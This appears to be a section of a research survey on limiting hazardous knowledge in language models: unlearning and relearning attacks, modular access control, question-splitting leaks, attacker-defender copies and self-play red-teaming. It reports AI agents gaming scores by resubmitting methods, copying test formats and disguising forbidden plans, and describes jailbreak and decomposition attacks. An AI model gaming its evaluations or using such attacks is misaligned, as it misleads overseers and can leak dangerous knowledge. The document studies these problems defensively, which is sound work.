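Unlearning tries to remove knowledge that a model already has. The developer trains the model further on text it should forget and text it should retain. One common method, RMU, pushes the model's internal response to the text it should forget in a random direction while keeping its response to the other text steady. This takes much less compute than training a new model, but it also damages related knowledge. When Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to their largest filtered model, the increase in its loss on biology questions grew from 0.44 to 1.13.

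*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) gave an early warning that people can recover unlearned knowledge through ordinary conversation. The study used a model that had unlearned hazardous biology through RMU, and turned 43 WMDP questions into open-ended ones. Experienced human testers got the answers to 51.2% of the questions without changing the model. Six automated attacks together succeeded on 25.6%, and the best single attack succeeded on 11.6%. The comparison is uneven because the testers spent 240 hours and could choose which questions to attempt. But most of them had no technical background in biology, and an expert might have recovered more.

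More recent studies mostly try to undo unlearning by fine-tuning the model on the forgotten subject. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tested the unlearning method NPO on a model with 7 billion parameters. After unlearning, the model answered 26% of the biology questions correctly, about the same as guessing. Three passes of fine-tuning raised this to 51%. In a test that varied the number of training examples, 60 were enough to reach 63%. With the paper's proposed protection, the same 60 examples brought accuracy to only 36%.

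A good score straight after unlearning can be misleading. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), the methods that looked best before fine-tuning tended to weaken the most afterwards. One model unlearned with RMU scored near chance, then recovered 28 percentage points.

Newer methods do better, but not well enough to rely on against someone who has the weights. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compared models that had initially forgotten equally well and found that its method left less knowledge to recover. However, *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) tested several well-known methods and found that none prevented relearning once the attacker had tried enough values of the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the weights. Tuning an attack this way might also defeat the newer protections.

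Further training can undo a safeguard by accident, so relearning can matter even if the developer keeps the assistant's weights private and museum visitors cannot fine-tune it. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit-breaking, a related method that scrambles a model's processing of hazardous text. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly made it ineffective, whereas the models trained on filtered data still lacked the hazardous knowledge. If the museum's assistant learns through training updates, somebody has to check after each one that earlier restrictions still hold.

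Unlearning is also harder with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) found that RMU could remove the final answer while the written reasoning still pointed to it. The models also became worse at reasoning.

A milder option is to leave the weights unchanged and redirect the model's internal activity as it answers. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) reports that this cut accuracy on WMDP's computer security questions from 43.10% to 26.47%, while a general knowledge score fell by less than one point. An operator can switch the redirection off for a trusted user, but anyone with a copy of the weights can also switch it off, so it only makes sense for a model the operator hosts.

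### Knowledge that can be switched off

A developer could also keep dangerous knowledge in a separate part of the model from the start. Shilov and colleagues did this with biology in a small model trained on Wikipedia. They reserved some weights for biology, kept text labelled as biology from changing the other weights, and set the reserved weights to zero after training. Restoring the biology then took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, compared with 13 million after RMU and 85 to 92 million after filtering. The method made training on general knowledge 6% less efficient.

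Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea so that an operator can keep the knowledge and turn it on or off. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each sensitive field to every layer of the model. The output of a layer is

h_out = Σ mᵢ Eᵢ(h_in),

where E₁ is the main block of the layer, which is always on, and the other Eᵢ are the modules. The operator sets mᵢ to 1 to include a module and 0 to leave it out. During training, virology text always updates the virology module. In their main experiment it also updated the shared weights about half the time. More sharing makes the model better at virology, but leaves more behind when the module is off.

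The main test used a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each module can be switched on or off, so a single training run gives 16 possible versions of the model. Roland and colleagues score each version in each field by comparing it with an ordinary model partway through training. A score of 0.60 on virology means that the version predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through its training. Lower scores are better for fields that are switched off.

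With complete labels, GRAM removed knowledge about as well as filtering did. When the researchers labelled only half of the training data, GRAM scored 0.60 on the fields that were switched off, while filtering scored 0.85. They suggest that once a module specialises in virology, it also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology text. This could be valuable because no developer can label everything correctly. GRAM also resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did. However, the attack used only about half a million tokens, and the researchers expect a larger one to recover some of the knowledge.

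In further experiments, the gap between a module being on and off widened as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, though even the largest was far smaller than a leading model. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and is not sure it ever will. Nobody has tested whether the separation survives the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, and some dangerous knowledge may be too entangled with useful knowledge to separate.

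GRAM would give a hosted model access roles similar to the museum's, with virology knowledge turned on for a vetted laboratory and off for everyone else. However, it assumes that the developer has all the data and has chosen the sensitive fields before training starts. It does not yet offer a way to put a new item into a separate module after release.

### Why removed knowledge can still come out

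Deleting a document has little effect if the model already knows what was in it. If the museum deleted a report on a famous art theft, the assistant might still describe the theft from its pretraining. *ARBITER* mentions this problem of models answering from internal knowledge instead of retrieved documents. The uplift test gives some warning, because if the misusing copy succeeds just as often without a document, deleting that document will not stop it.

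The model may also infer a fact from what remains. Suppose one document says engineers always service the alarms the day after a board meeting, and another gives the meeting dates. Removing the calendar then doesn't hide the service dates. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) sets a stricter standard for unlearning, under which a fact is deeply unlearned only if nobody can deduce it from the facts the model retains, using a given set of rules. The best solution removes as few other facts as possible. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes how to work backwards from the target to find which supporting facts to remove. In the museum's case, hiding the rule about board meetings as well would be enough, and staff could keep the meeting dates.

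Supporting facts are harder to find when each one is only a faint hint. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers fine-tuned a model only on the distances between an unnamed city and various known ones. The model could then identify the city as Paris and answer questions about it, although no training document had named it. A filter that reads one document at a time would have passed them all. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) therefore proposes to test whether removed knowledge stays inaccessible under both multi-step reasoning and attempts to recover it.

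Looking up a fact can be even easier. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave their models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models had never learned these facts, but they did well because they could read the answers in the passages. Circuit-breaking helped defend against this, but no defence they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied passages.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that this weakness can be useful. A developer could filter sensitive knowledge out of the weights, store it in a database, and let the model retrieve it only for trusted users. This would suit the two-copy method particularly well, because the knowledge would be in readable documents whose permissions people can change in minutes.

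A permission on a document does not help if the attacker can get the answer in harmless-looking parts. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, had a small model break a forbidden question into innocent ones, put them to a larger and better-protected model, and combine the answers. This resembles the attacks with several models in the previous section, but Glukhov and colleagues measure how much the attacker learns:

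leakage = p₂ × log(p₂ / p₁).

Here p₁ is the probability the small model gives to the correct answer beforehand, and p₂ is the probability afterwards. The first p₂ discounts gains that leave the attacker almost as ignorant as before. With natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% scores 1.98, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, which is also ninefold, scores only 0.02.

In a test on 744 WMDP questions that safety filters had flagged as dangerous, splitting up the questions extracted more information than a standard automated jailbreak and set off the filters less often. It worked about as well when the larger model had been through RMU. Each answer was acceptable by itself, so the result is probably not just a flaw in one particular filter.

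To prevent this, a defence has to limit how much a user can learn from all the answers together. Glukhov and colleagues prove that such a limit also makes the system less useful to honest users, because they need some of the same information. The museum could track what each visitor has asked and become more cautious as the answers add up, but this would annoy an enthusiast who asks about every gallery, and a thief could get around it by opening a second account.

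### The restrictions compared

| Restriction | Can the operator undo it? | Cost to legitimate users | Main way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Yes, from a backup | Everyone loses the document | The model knows or can infer the content |
| Redaction | Yes, if the original survives | Everyone loses the hidden details | Other documents reveal the details |
| Access by role | Yes, by changing a permission | People with the wrong role lose access | Wrong labels, or authorised users who pass it on |
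| Question filter | Yes, at any time | Slower answers and wrongful refusals | Harmless-looking partial questions |
| Filtering training data | Only by further training | Nobody can use the missing knowledge | Someone supplies the missing text |
| Unlearning | Yes, from saved weights | Related knowledge suffers | Fine-tuning, sometimes by accident |
| Switchable modules | Yes, by turning a module on | Users without the module lose that field | Knowledge too entangled to separate |
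| Refusal training and classifiers, which leave the knowledge in place | Yes, from saved weights or by switching off the classifier | Refusals of harmless requests | Jailbreaks |

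## How the defending copy turns an attack into a proposal

After the misusing copy finds a way to cause harm, the defending copy must choose a restriction and argue for it. No one has published an example of this for a knowledge base. The closest working example is software repair, where one AI agent breaks into a program, a second rewrites the code, and a test shows whether the break-in still works.

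In an invented example of what the defending copy has to work with, an online shop runs an assistant that answers questions from customers and staff. Someone adds a note saying that staff verify customers by order number and postcode. An older document about packaging mentions that parcel labels show both. Anyone who reads the two documents can work out that a discarded box might be enough to take over a customer's account.

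The misusing copy attacks a practice version of the shop with made-up accounts. It takes over an account in 4 of 200 trials without the note and in 58 of 200 with it, an uplift of 27 percentage points. With the note in place, the assistant answers 188 of 200 ordinary staff questions correctly.

### What goes in

The defending copy needs a record of the attack, a list of the items the attack used, and a sample of legitimate questions. The record holds the attacker's questions, the assistant's answers, the access the attacker had, and the judge's verdict. It should also let someone rerun the attack.

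*P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet et al., 2026) applies this rule in a system that repairs security flaws in C, C++ and Java programs. An attack enters the record only if it works when a separate program reruns it. Each rerun has three possible results: the attack works, the repair blocks it, or the test is inconclusive, perhaps because the program failed to start. An inconclusive run does not count in the repair's favor. Without that third result, a shop whose assistant crashed during testing would appear to have stopped every attack.

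The defending copy should be able to read the record but not change it. In P2Patch, the controlling program restores any attack file that the repairing agent edits or deletes, since destroying the evidence would be an easy way to pass. The staff questions need the same protection.

A list of the items used lets the defending copy concentrate on two documents instead of the whole store. *CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that this helps. In its contest, AI attackers hide flaws in software and AI reviewers try to find them. Claude Sonnet 5 caught 90% of 143 attacks when it saw only the altered pieces of work and those that depended on them, but 80% of the same attacks when it also saw the surrounding history. The defending copy should still be able to search the rest of the store, because another document could contain the same information as the note.

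The legitimate questions can come from the shop's logs, but the logs may contain few that are close to the attack. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that could supply more. It starts from one example of a model misbehaving, writes questions that might cause the same misbehavior, and makes a harmless version of each by replacing the harmful part. In the shop, a question about passing verification as somebody else would become a new employee's question about verifying a caller. Such pairs help reveal a crude restriction, because it will block both questions.

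### What comes out

A proposal needs enough detail for a person to judge it and for a program to test it. For the shop, one might look like this:

| Part of the proposal | Example |
|---|---|
| Change | Only signed-in staff can retrieve the verification note. The packaging document stays open. |
| Reason | The route needs both documents, and customers do not need the note. |
| Expected side effects | Temporary staff without accounts lose access. About 1 staff question in 100 fails. |
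| Test | Rerun the successful attacks, then make 200 new attempts and ask the 200 staff questions. |
| Way to undo it | Restore the old permission, which the system has saved. |

The defending copy should commit to a prediction of its proposal's side effects before anybody runs the test. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, impose a similar rule on AI agents that propose ways to correct badly behaved models. The system locks each agent's write-up before the agent sees a result, so it cannot adjust its explanation afterwards. Another model compares the write-up with the code and rejects the proposal if they differ in any important way. The shop could similarly check that the permission change does what the proposal describes and nothing more.

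A persuasive reason is weak evidence that a restriction works. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated safety research could look compelling while containing serious errors that both people and AI agents miss. A reason is more useful if someone can check it. Here the reason is that the route needs both documents, so the shop can remove each in turn and see whether the attacks fail.

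The undo step helps in testing as well as in emergencies. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) requires an attack to work on the original program, fail after the patch, and work again once the patch is removed. All 23 patches from its prototype passed, though only 11 were for an independent project. If the shop restored the old permission and the attacks still failed, something other than the proposal would have stopped them.

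The best fix may also lie outside the knowledge base. According to *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026), a good patch repairs the fault at its source instead of only preventing the observed crash. The shop's underlying fault is that it verifies people by details on the outside of every parcel. Hiding the note makes this harder to discover, but a customer who has phoned the shop once already knows which details staff ask for. The defending copy can't change the procedure, but it should be able to recommend a change in its proposal.

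### Putting a price on lost answers

A proposal has to reduce attacks without making the assistant much less useful. A simple score combines the two:

S = (A₀ − A₁) − λ(L₀ − L₁).

A₀ and A₁ are the attack success rates before and after the restriction. L₀ and L₁ are the shares of legitimate questions that the assistant answers correctly before and after it. The weight λ (lambda) sets the penalty for over-restriction. With λ = 0.5, losing two percentage points of legitimate success cancels the gain from preventing one percentage point of attack success. Making no change scores zero.

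One way to choose λ is to estimate what each kind of failure costs:

λ = (legitimate questions × cost of a failed answer) / (attacks × cost of a successful attack).

Suppose staff ask 1,000 questions a week like those in the sample, and each wrong answer wastes £2 of somebody's time. The shop expects 10 takeover attempts a week, and each successful one costs £400. Then λ = 2,000 / 4,000 = 0.5, and the expected weekly saving is S × £4,000.

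The person who sets λ should be responsible for both costs. In the shop, this could be the head of customer service, with advice from the fraud team. She should set it before seeing any results, and the £400 should include customers' losses as well as the shop's. Neither copy should influence the choice, because a defending copy that could choose its own λ would score best with λ close to zero, where wrong answers for staff hardly count.

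### Three proposals for the shop

The defending copy drafts three proposals. It could delete the note, limit it to staff, or redact it so that it mentions only "two details from the order". Repeating both tests for each proposal gives these invented results:

| Proposal | Successful attacks out of 200 | Correct staff answers out of 200 | Fall in attack success | Fall in staff success | Score with λ = 0.5 |
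|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 58 | 188 | 0 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| Delete the note | 5 | 96 | 26.5 points | 46 points | 3.5 points |
| Staff-only access | 6 | 186 | 26 points | 1 point | 25.5 points |
| Redact the note | 22 | 150 | 18 points | 19 points | 8.5 points |

Staff-only access is clearly the best option. It would save the shop about £1,020 a week, compared with £140 for deletion. This choice hardly depends on λ. Deletion would only come first if λ were below about 0.011, meaning the shop would accept 90 points of lost staff answers to prevent one point of attack success. Redaction can't come first at any λ because staff-only access did better on both tests. But if λ is above about 0.58, deletion scores below zero, which makes it worse than leaving the note alone.

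The attack results alone can't distinguish deletion from staff-only access. The 95% interval for the true rate is about 1.4% to 6.4% with 6 successes in 200 trials, and about 1.1% to 5.7% with 5. Reliably detecting a real difference between 2.5% and 3% would take roughly 17,000 trials of each proposal. The shop doesn't need to run them, because the proposals differ by 90 staff answers and their scores differ by 22 points, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

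Deletion also gives a rough check on the noise. It returns the store to its state before the note arrived, when 4 of 200 attacks succeeded, so the fifth success is presumably due to chance.

Even if every attack failed, the shop couldn't conclude that the route was closed. An attack that works 1.5% of the time has about a 5% chance of failing 200 times in a row (0.985²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 200 failures wouldn't rule out a success rate of about 1.5%. Lowering the upper limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a success.

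The choice of staff questions can affect the score more than chance does. Deletion appears to lower staff success so much because about half the questions in the sample need the note. If only 20 of the 200 had needed it, deletion would have lowered staff success by about 10 points, and its score would have risen to about 21.5. The shop would then have to raise λ, because the wider sample would represent many more questions each week, so whoever sets λ has to know what is in the sample.

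For harms too serious to trade against convenience, the shop could limit the rate of successful attacks. Zhang and colleagues aimed for a safety failure rate below 5% and a loss of at most 1% on tests of general ability, then tried to minimise wrongful refusals. With the same 5% limit on attacks, the shop would reject redaction and choose staff-only access over deletion. But the interval for staff-only access reaches 6.4%, so 200 trials are not enough to show that it meets the limit. If the rate stayed at 3%, about 500 trials would be enough.

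### When breaking something counts as a repair

Software patches can also stop an attack by breaking the program. *ExploreRepair* (2026) defines a patch as plausible if it stops the known attack, and successful if it also passes the program's ordinary tests. Its overfitting rate is the share of all cases in which the patch is plausible but not successful. Deleting the shop's note would count as plausible, but it would fail a test made up of staff questions. Reporting both results alongside S shows whether a low score comes from attacks that still work or from answers that staff can no longer get.

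CyberDual shows how well AI reviewers can defend against attacks, and why catching attacks is not enough. In Yang and colleagues' tests on 14 open-source software libraries, attackers running on six different models had to hide a flaw in ordinary maintenance work and write a program that exploited it. Three reviewers, running on Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-6-Sol, saw the altered code but not the exploit, and had to repair any flaw they found. An independent grader then ran the exploit on the code each reviewer left, so reviewers got no credit for a confident report alone.

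The attackers produced 1,088 working attacks, of which Sonnet 5 caught 85%, Opus 4.8 caught 88% and GPT-6-Sol caught 91%. Reviewers missed far more attacks when the flaw was easier to disguise. At most 2.3% of working attacks got past any one reviewer when the attackers had only a description of a maintenance task, compared with 17% to 24% when they could spread the flaw across a real history of 50 to 199 changes. GLM 5.3, which has public weights, was the strongest attacker against Sonnet 5. It succeeded in 17% of its opportunities, while no closed model exceeded 11%.

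When the Claude reviewers missed an attack, they usually approved it, whereas in 79 of its 100 misses GPT-6-Sol rejected the attack but then repaired the wrong code. A defending copy could similarly restrict the shop's refund policy, give a sensible reason, and leave the verification route open. Rerunning the attack would expose the error even if the proposal read well. GPT-6-Sol also caught 69% of the attacks that Sonnet 5 missed, so a second opinion from another developer's model could be worth having.

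Reviewers that wrote their own tests caught the attack more often. Sonnet 5 wrote no test input in 60% of the reviews where it missed the attack, compared with 27% of those where it caught the attack. This is only a correlation, since a reviewer that already suspects a flaw is more likely to test for it. Still, it is a reason to require the defending copy to include a test in every proposal.

The catch rates leave out most of the harm from over-restriction, in effect setting λ to zero except in the most extreme cases. A reviewer gets no credit for reversing the whole change or leaving code that won't build, but the grader doesn't check whether the repaired code still works as intended. Some catches may therefore have come from removing useful features. Yang and colleagues also did not measure how often the reviewers rejected harmless changes.

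Yang and colleagues propose a training setup that rewards the attacker when its exploit still works after review. They would reward the reviewer when its code builds and stops the exploit, unless it reversed the whole change or tampered with the crash reports. They would also give the reviewer harmless changes from the projects' real histories, so that it could not earn the reward by deleting or rewriting code broadly. They have not run this training. The shop's staff questions would serve the same purpose as the harmless changes.

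### Attackers who change their approach

The misusing copy succeeded in 6 of 200 attacks, but it had learned its tactics before the restriction existed. Some of its attempts will have targeted a note it could no longer retrieve, while a real attacker would soon try something else. The shop should therefore retrain the misusing copy on the restricted store and test again.

In experiments by Iranmanesh and colleagues, after the repairing agent had blocked the first attack, the attacking agent looked for another way to exploit the same flaw. It found one in 41 of 101 runs. Later rounds were not clearly safer, though only eight runs reached the fourth. The researchers did not automatically check whether each new attack differed in substance from the earlier ones, so 41% is an upper limit on the share of runs that found a truly new route.

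Every new attack that worked was added to a permanent list, and the final patch had to block every attack on that list. The museum's file of successful attack routes would serve the same purpose.

An attacker that adapts can also make a defence look much worse. In *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), one model talked to another and tried to make it break its instructions. When the defender had no extra training, an adapting attacker cut the rate at which the defender followed its instructions from 54.3% to 27.2%.

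Suppose the retrained copy succeeds in 18 of 200 attempts against staff-only access, perhaps because staff have pasted the procedure into public replies. The score falls from 25.5 points to 19.5, and the defending copy has a new route to block. To compare the proposals again, the shop would have to retrain the misusing copy separately against each one. Otherwise staff-only access would face a better attacker than the other proposals would.

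The shop also needs held-out attacks, which neither copy has seen. A retrained attacker's attacks target one restriction, but held-out attacks stay the same, so they allow a fair comparison between restrictions. People outside the team that trains the copies should write the held-out attacks.

Iranmanesh and colleagues tested patches for real software flaws against two sets of held-out attacks. The first set contained attacks that the official fix stops. A single repair attempt, with no attack to learn from, blocked 78.1% of them on average, and the full system blocked 84.7%. On the second set, attacks that still worked after the official fix, the average rose from 42.1% to 62.5%. Most of the improvement came from repeatedly attacking the patches, and the average cost per flaw rose from $0.45 to $2.09. The full system still let through about 15% of the first set, although its accepted patches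 had blocked every attack it found while building them.

Held-out attacks become a less reliable test once they influence a decision. Chen and colleagues used a held-out benchmark to choose which methods to study further, so they treated it as part of the selection process and used a separate audit for the final test. If the shop uses its held-out attacks to choose among three proposals, it needs another set to estimate how well the chosen one works.

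### AI agents that propose fixes

The study by Chen and colleagues, published in August 2026 through Anthropic's fellowship programme, tested how well AI agents propose fixes when they can measure their progress. For each of ten kinds of model misbehaviour, including deception and compliance with jailbreaks, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour, received a score, and tried again. The agents could not use answers from a stronger model as training data.

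The score measured how much a method closed the gap between the original model's result and a perfect one. Each kind of misbehaviour had three to five tests, and the researchers combined their scores with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if even one test showed no improvement. The shop could use the same rule across several misuse goals, so that a large improvement against account takeovers could not make up for a failure to stop refund fraud.

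Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the misbehaviour. The leading methods beat the original model on held-out tests in all ten cases. But when the agents had only one test to improve on, the gains did not carry over to new tests. A defending copy that is given only one successful attack could easily have the same problem.

The agents also did better than people, though the comparison was uneven. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to develop an idea, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven kinds of misbehaviour they covered. But the researchers could not test an idea and use the result to improve it. The agents' best result came from about 150 scored attempts, which also makes it look somewhat better than it was. The comparison mostly shows the value of quick feedback. A defending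 copy could get quick feedback too, because changing a permission and rerunning the tests doesn't take long.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 proposed training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a more capable model. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. So the defending copy may not need to be as capable as the system it protects, at least when good tests exist.

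The side effects were larger than some descriptions of the study suggest. Anthropic published a version on its Alignment Science blog under the confident title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and wrote in its summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities". Chen and colleagues rejected a method only if its whole 95% interval on a test of general ability fell below the original model's interval. Because the tests had 200 to 300 questions, a method could lose about 11 points and still pass. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

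The same rule would be too lenient for the shop because it would pass a proposal that cut correct staff answers from 188 to 172 out of 200, a loss of 8 points. The score S would at least subtract 4 points for that loss. If the shop sets a limit instead, it should require the whole interval to stay above the lowest acceptable level of staff success, so that a proposal that causes a large loss cannot pass just because the test was small.

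Monitoring also flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance. In others, the agent copied the format of the tests into its training data or disguised a forbidden plan. The researchers reported no results from these attempts, but they caution that a model that pursued reward more strongly might hide its cheating better.

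The defending copy could easily beat the shop's test by resubmitting the same restriction. A restriction that lets through 3% of attacks has about a 6% chance of allowing two or fewer successes in 200 trials. If the defending copy could submit it 20 times and keep the best result, the chance of getting at least one such result would be about 71%. The shop should therefore record every submission, treat a reworded version of the same restriction as a repeat, and combine the results of repeated tests instead of keeping the best one.

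## Training the two copies against each other

The online shop had to retrain its misusing copy after each restriction, because a real attacker would adapt too. In self-play, this retraining is continuous, and the attacker and defender both learn from their contests. Researchers have mostly used self-play against jailbreaks, where the defender replies to a prompt, and against prompt injection, where the defender is an agent doing a task.

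### The game and its safety theorem

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, treat the contest as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The attacker writes a prompt a, the defender writes a reply d, and a judge gives the pair a score r(a, d) between −1 and 1. An unsafe reply scores −1. A safe reply scores 0 or more, depending on how helpful it is. The attacker tries to make the average score as low as possible and the defender tries to make it as high as possible:

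min_A max_D E[r(a, d)].

A and D are the two sides' strategies, and E is the average over the prompts and replies they produce. The game is at a Nash equilibrium when neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. According to the theorem, the defender at such an equilibrium replies safely to every possible prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that, at equilibrium, some prompt gets an unsafe reply. The attacker could bring the average score down to −1 by sending that prompt every time, so its equilibrium strategy must already keep the score at −1 or lower. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing everything, so it would gain by switching, which contradicts the assumption that the game was at equilibrium.

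The theorem depends on three assumptions. A refusal must score at least 0. The judge must be right, because "safe" here only means that the judge rates the reply as safe. Training must also reach an equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues say they do not guarantee.

The proof also assumes the defender always gives the same reply to a given prompt, whereas language models usually sample their replies at random. Suppose the attacker always sends a harmful request for which the best possible score is 0, and the defender refuses it. The defender answers another prompt with a helpful reply worth 0.5 in 80% of cases and an unsafe reply worth −1 in the other 20%. The average score for that prompt is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the attacker has no reason to switch to it. The game is therefore at equilibrium even though the defender would answer that prompt unsafely 20% of the time.

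In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) close this gap with a stricter condition, subgame perfect equilibrium. The defender must give the best reply to every prompt, including those the attacker doesn't use, so none of its replies scores below a refusal. They acknowledge that finding such an equilibrium exactly is generally infeasible for a language model.

Neither theorem ensures that the defender is useful. If the attacker sends only requests that deserve a refusal, a defender that refuses everything can be at equilibrium. The defender therefore has to train on harmless requests too, and *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) mixes them in for this reason.

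### How Self-RedTeam trains one model in both roles

Liu and colleagues' method, Self-RedTeam, has one model play attacker or defender depending on its instructions. It starts from 26,000 requests, half harmful and half harmless. The attacker rewrites half of each kind, and the rest go to the defender unchanged. The attacker has to disguise a harmful request without losing its purpose, and make a harmless request look suspicious while keeping it harmless.

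Both roles write out private reasoning before they answer, and the opponent sees only the answer. A judge model, WildGuard, then decides whether the request was harmful, whether the reply was harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal. The defender earns one reward for avoiding a harmful reply and another for refusing only when it should. The attacker's rewards are the exact opposite. If each reward is worth one point, the main outcomes are:

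| Request | Reply | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
| Harmful | Harmless answer | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Harmless answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |

The attacker therefore gets a higher reward when the defender wrongly refuses a harmless request than when it answers properly. Both roles are also rewarded for keeping their reasoning separate from their answer, and the attacker is rewarded for keeping harmful requests harmful and harmless ones harmless. These extra rewards are not zero-sum, but Liu and colleagues interpret them as approximate limits on each side's strategies, so that the theorem still applies to the rest of the game.

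Before updating the model, the method normalises each result using the average and standard deviation for its role. Suppose the attacker wins one contest in ten, with a win worth +1 and a loss −1. Its average is −0.8 and its standard deviation is 0.6, so the win counts as (1 + 0.8)/0.6 = +3 and each loss as about −0.33. Training therefore strongly reinforces the one attack that worked. If the method pooled both roles, the average would be 0 and the standard deviation 1. The win would count as only +1 and each loss as −1, so the model would mostly learn that attacking is bad and defending is good. Liu and colleagues found separate normalisation critical for training one model in both roles.

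The model then updates on both roles at once and plays the next batch of contests. Training runs for 200 steps, and an experiment usually takes two to four hours on four graphics processors.

Self-play alone can make a model worse at ordinary conversation. Liu and colleagues found that the win rate of Qwen2.5-14B, a model with 14 billion parameters, against GPT-4o fell from 36.9% to 21.0% after self-play. Adding examples of ordinary helpful answers to the training raised the win rate to 38.1% but weakened the defence. The attack success rate on a hard set of disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak collection rose from 27.2% to 37.2%, still well below the original model's 74.2%.

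### What Self-RedTeam improved

Liu and colleagues trained five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, one of which had lost its safety training. They tested the models on 11 fixed benchmarks and three automated attack methods that adapt to the model. For the four models with their safety training intact, scores on harmful requests improved by an average of 33% to 45% relative to their starting values.

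The headline improvement of "up to 95%" matches a test of plain harmful requests, on which the Llama model's failure rate was already low and fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. Harder attacks still often worked. On WildJailbreak's disguised requests, the failure rate of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fell from 86.4% to 48.9%. On attacks spread over several turns of conversation, the same model's failure rate fell only from 88% to 80%, or from 44 to 40 of the 50 harmful goals tested.

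A defender could score well by learning WildGuard's quirks instead of becoming safer. To check this, Liu and colleagues trained a model with another judge, Qwen3Guard, and tested it with WildGuard. This model did better than the one trained with WildGuard on eight of 11 measures. Adaptive attacks, which other judges scored, also succeeded less often. The improvement is therefore probably real, although two judges could still miss the same kind of harm.

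The fairest comparison for self-play is with a defender trained on a fixed set of attacks and the same examples of ordinary conversation. For the largest Qwen model, self-play lowered the success rate of WildJailbreak's disguised attacks to 37.2%, compared with 50.5% for the fixed set. On a collection of well-known jailbreak prompts, the two methods performed almost equally. The self-play defender answered slightly fewer harmless requests that looked suspicious, 96.9% compared with 98.8%. The two methods took about the same time to train.

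Private reasoning mattered more for some models than for others. Without it, the Llama model answered 52.8% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 93.6% with private reasoning and the added conversation examples. Private reasoning made little difference for the largest Qwen model. A builder should measure refusals for each model instead of assuming that a training recipe will work equally well on all of them.

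### Separate models for attack and defence

MAGIC uses a separate model for each role. Wen and colleagues argue that opposite goals interfere with each other when the same weights are trained on both, although *Reflections and Fragments* (2026) measured only a slight conflict.

The untrained attacker often refused to rewrite harmful requests, so Wen and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples of 20 rewriting strategies. They then took turns training the two models, keeping one frozen while the other learned. The defender wrote several replies to each attack, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. The attacker learned the same way from several versions of each attack. The defender lost points for wrongly refusing requests as well as for giving harmful answers.

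On one test of disguised harmful requests, MAGIC reduced the attack success rate against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 36.5% to 2.3%. The rate with Self-RedTeam was 25.5%. This gap may overstate MAGIC's advantage because Qwen3Guard judged the test and was also the judge used to train MAGIC's defender, whereas Self-RedTeam's defender was trained with WildGuard. MAGIC's lead was smaller on a different test judged by GPT-4o. PAIR, a common automated jailbreak, succeeded in 25.3% of cases against MAGIC and 31.9% against Self-RedTeam. The strongest attack tested still succeeded against MAGIC in 54.7% of cases.

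Wen and colleagues also tested whether the attacker needs to learn. A defender trained against a frozen attacker was harder to break than one from joint training. WildJailbreak's disguised attacks succeeded against it in 12.7% of cases, compared with 19.8% for the jointly trained defender. But it answered only 81.2% of harmless requests in another test, compared with 94.5%, and it was worse at following ordinary instructions. In this experiment, joint training mainly reduced over-refusal, so counting only blocked attacks would have made it look worse than training against a frozen attacker.

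### Training the judge as well

Since the safety theorem depends on the judge, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TriPlay-RL*, train the judge along with the attacker and defender. They make three separate copies of one Qwen3 model and update the attacker, defender and judge in turn. Several other models vote on whether each reply is unsafe, a plain refusal, or safe and helpful, and the judge learns to predict the result.

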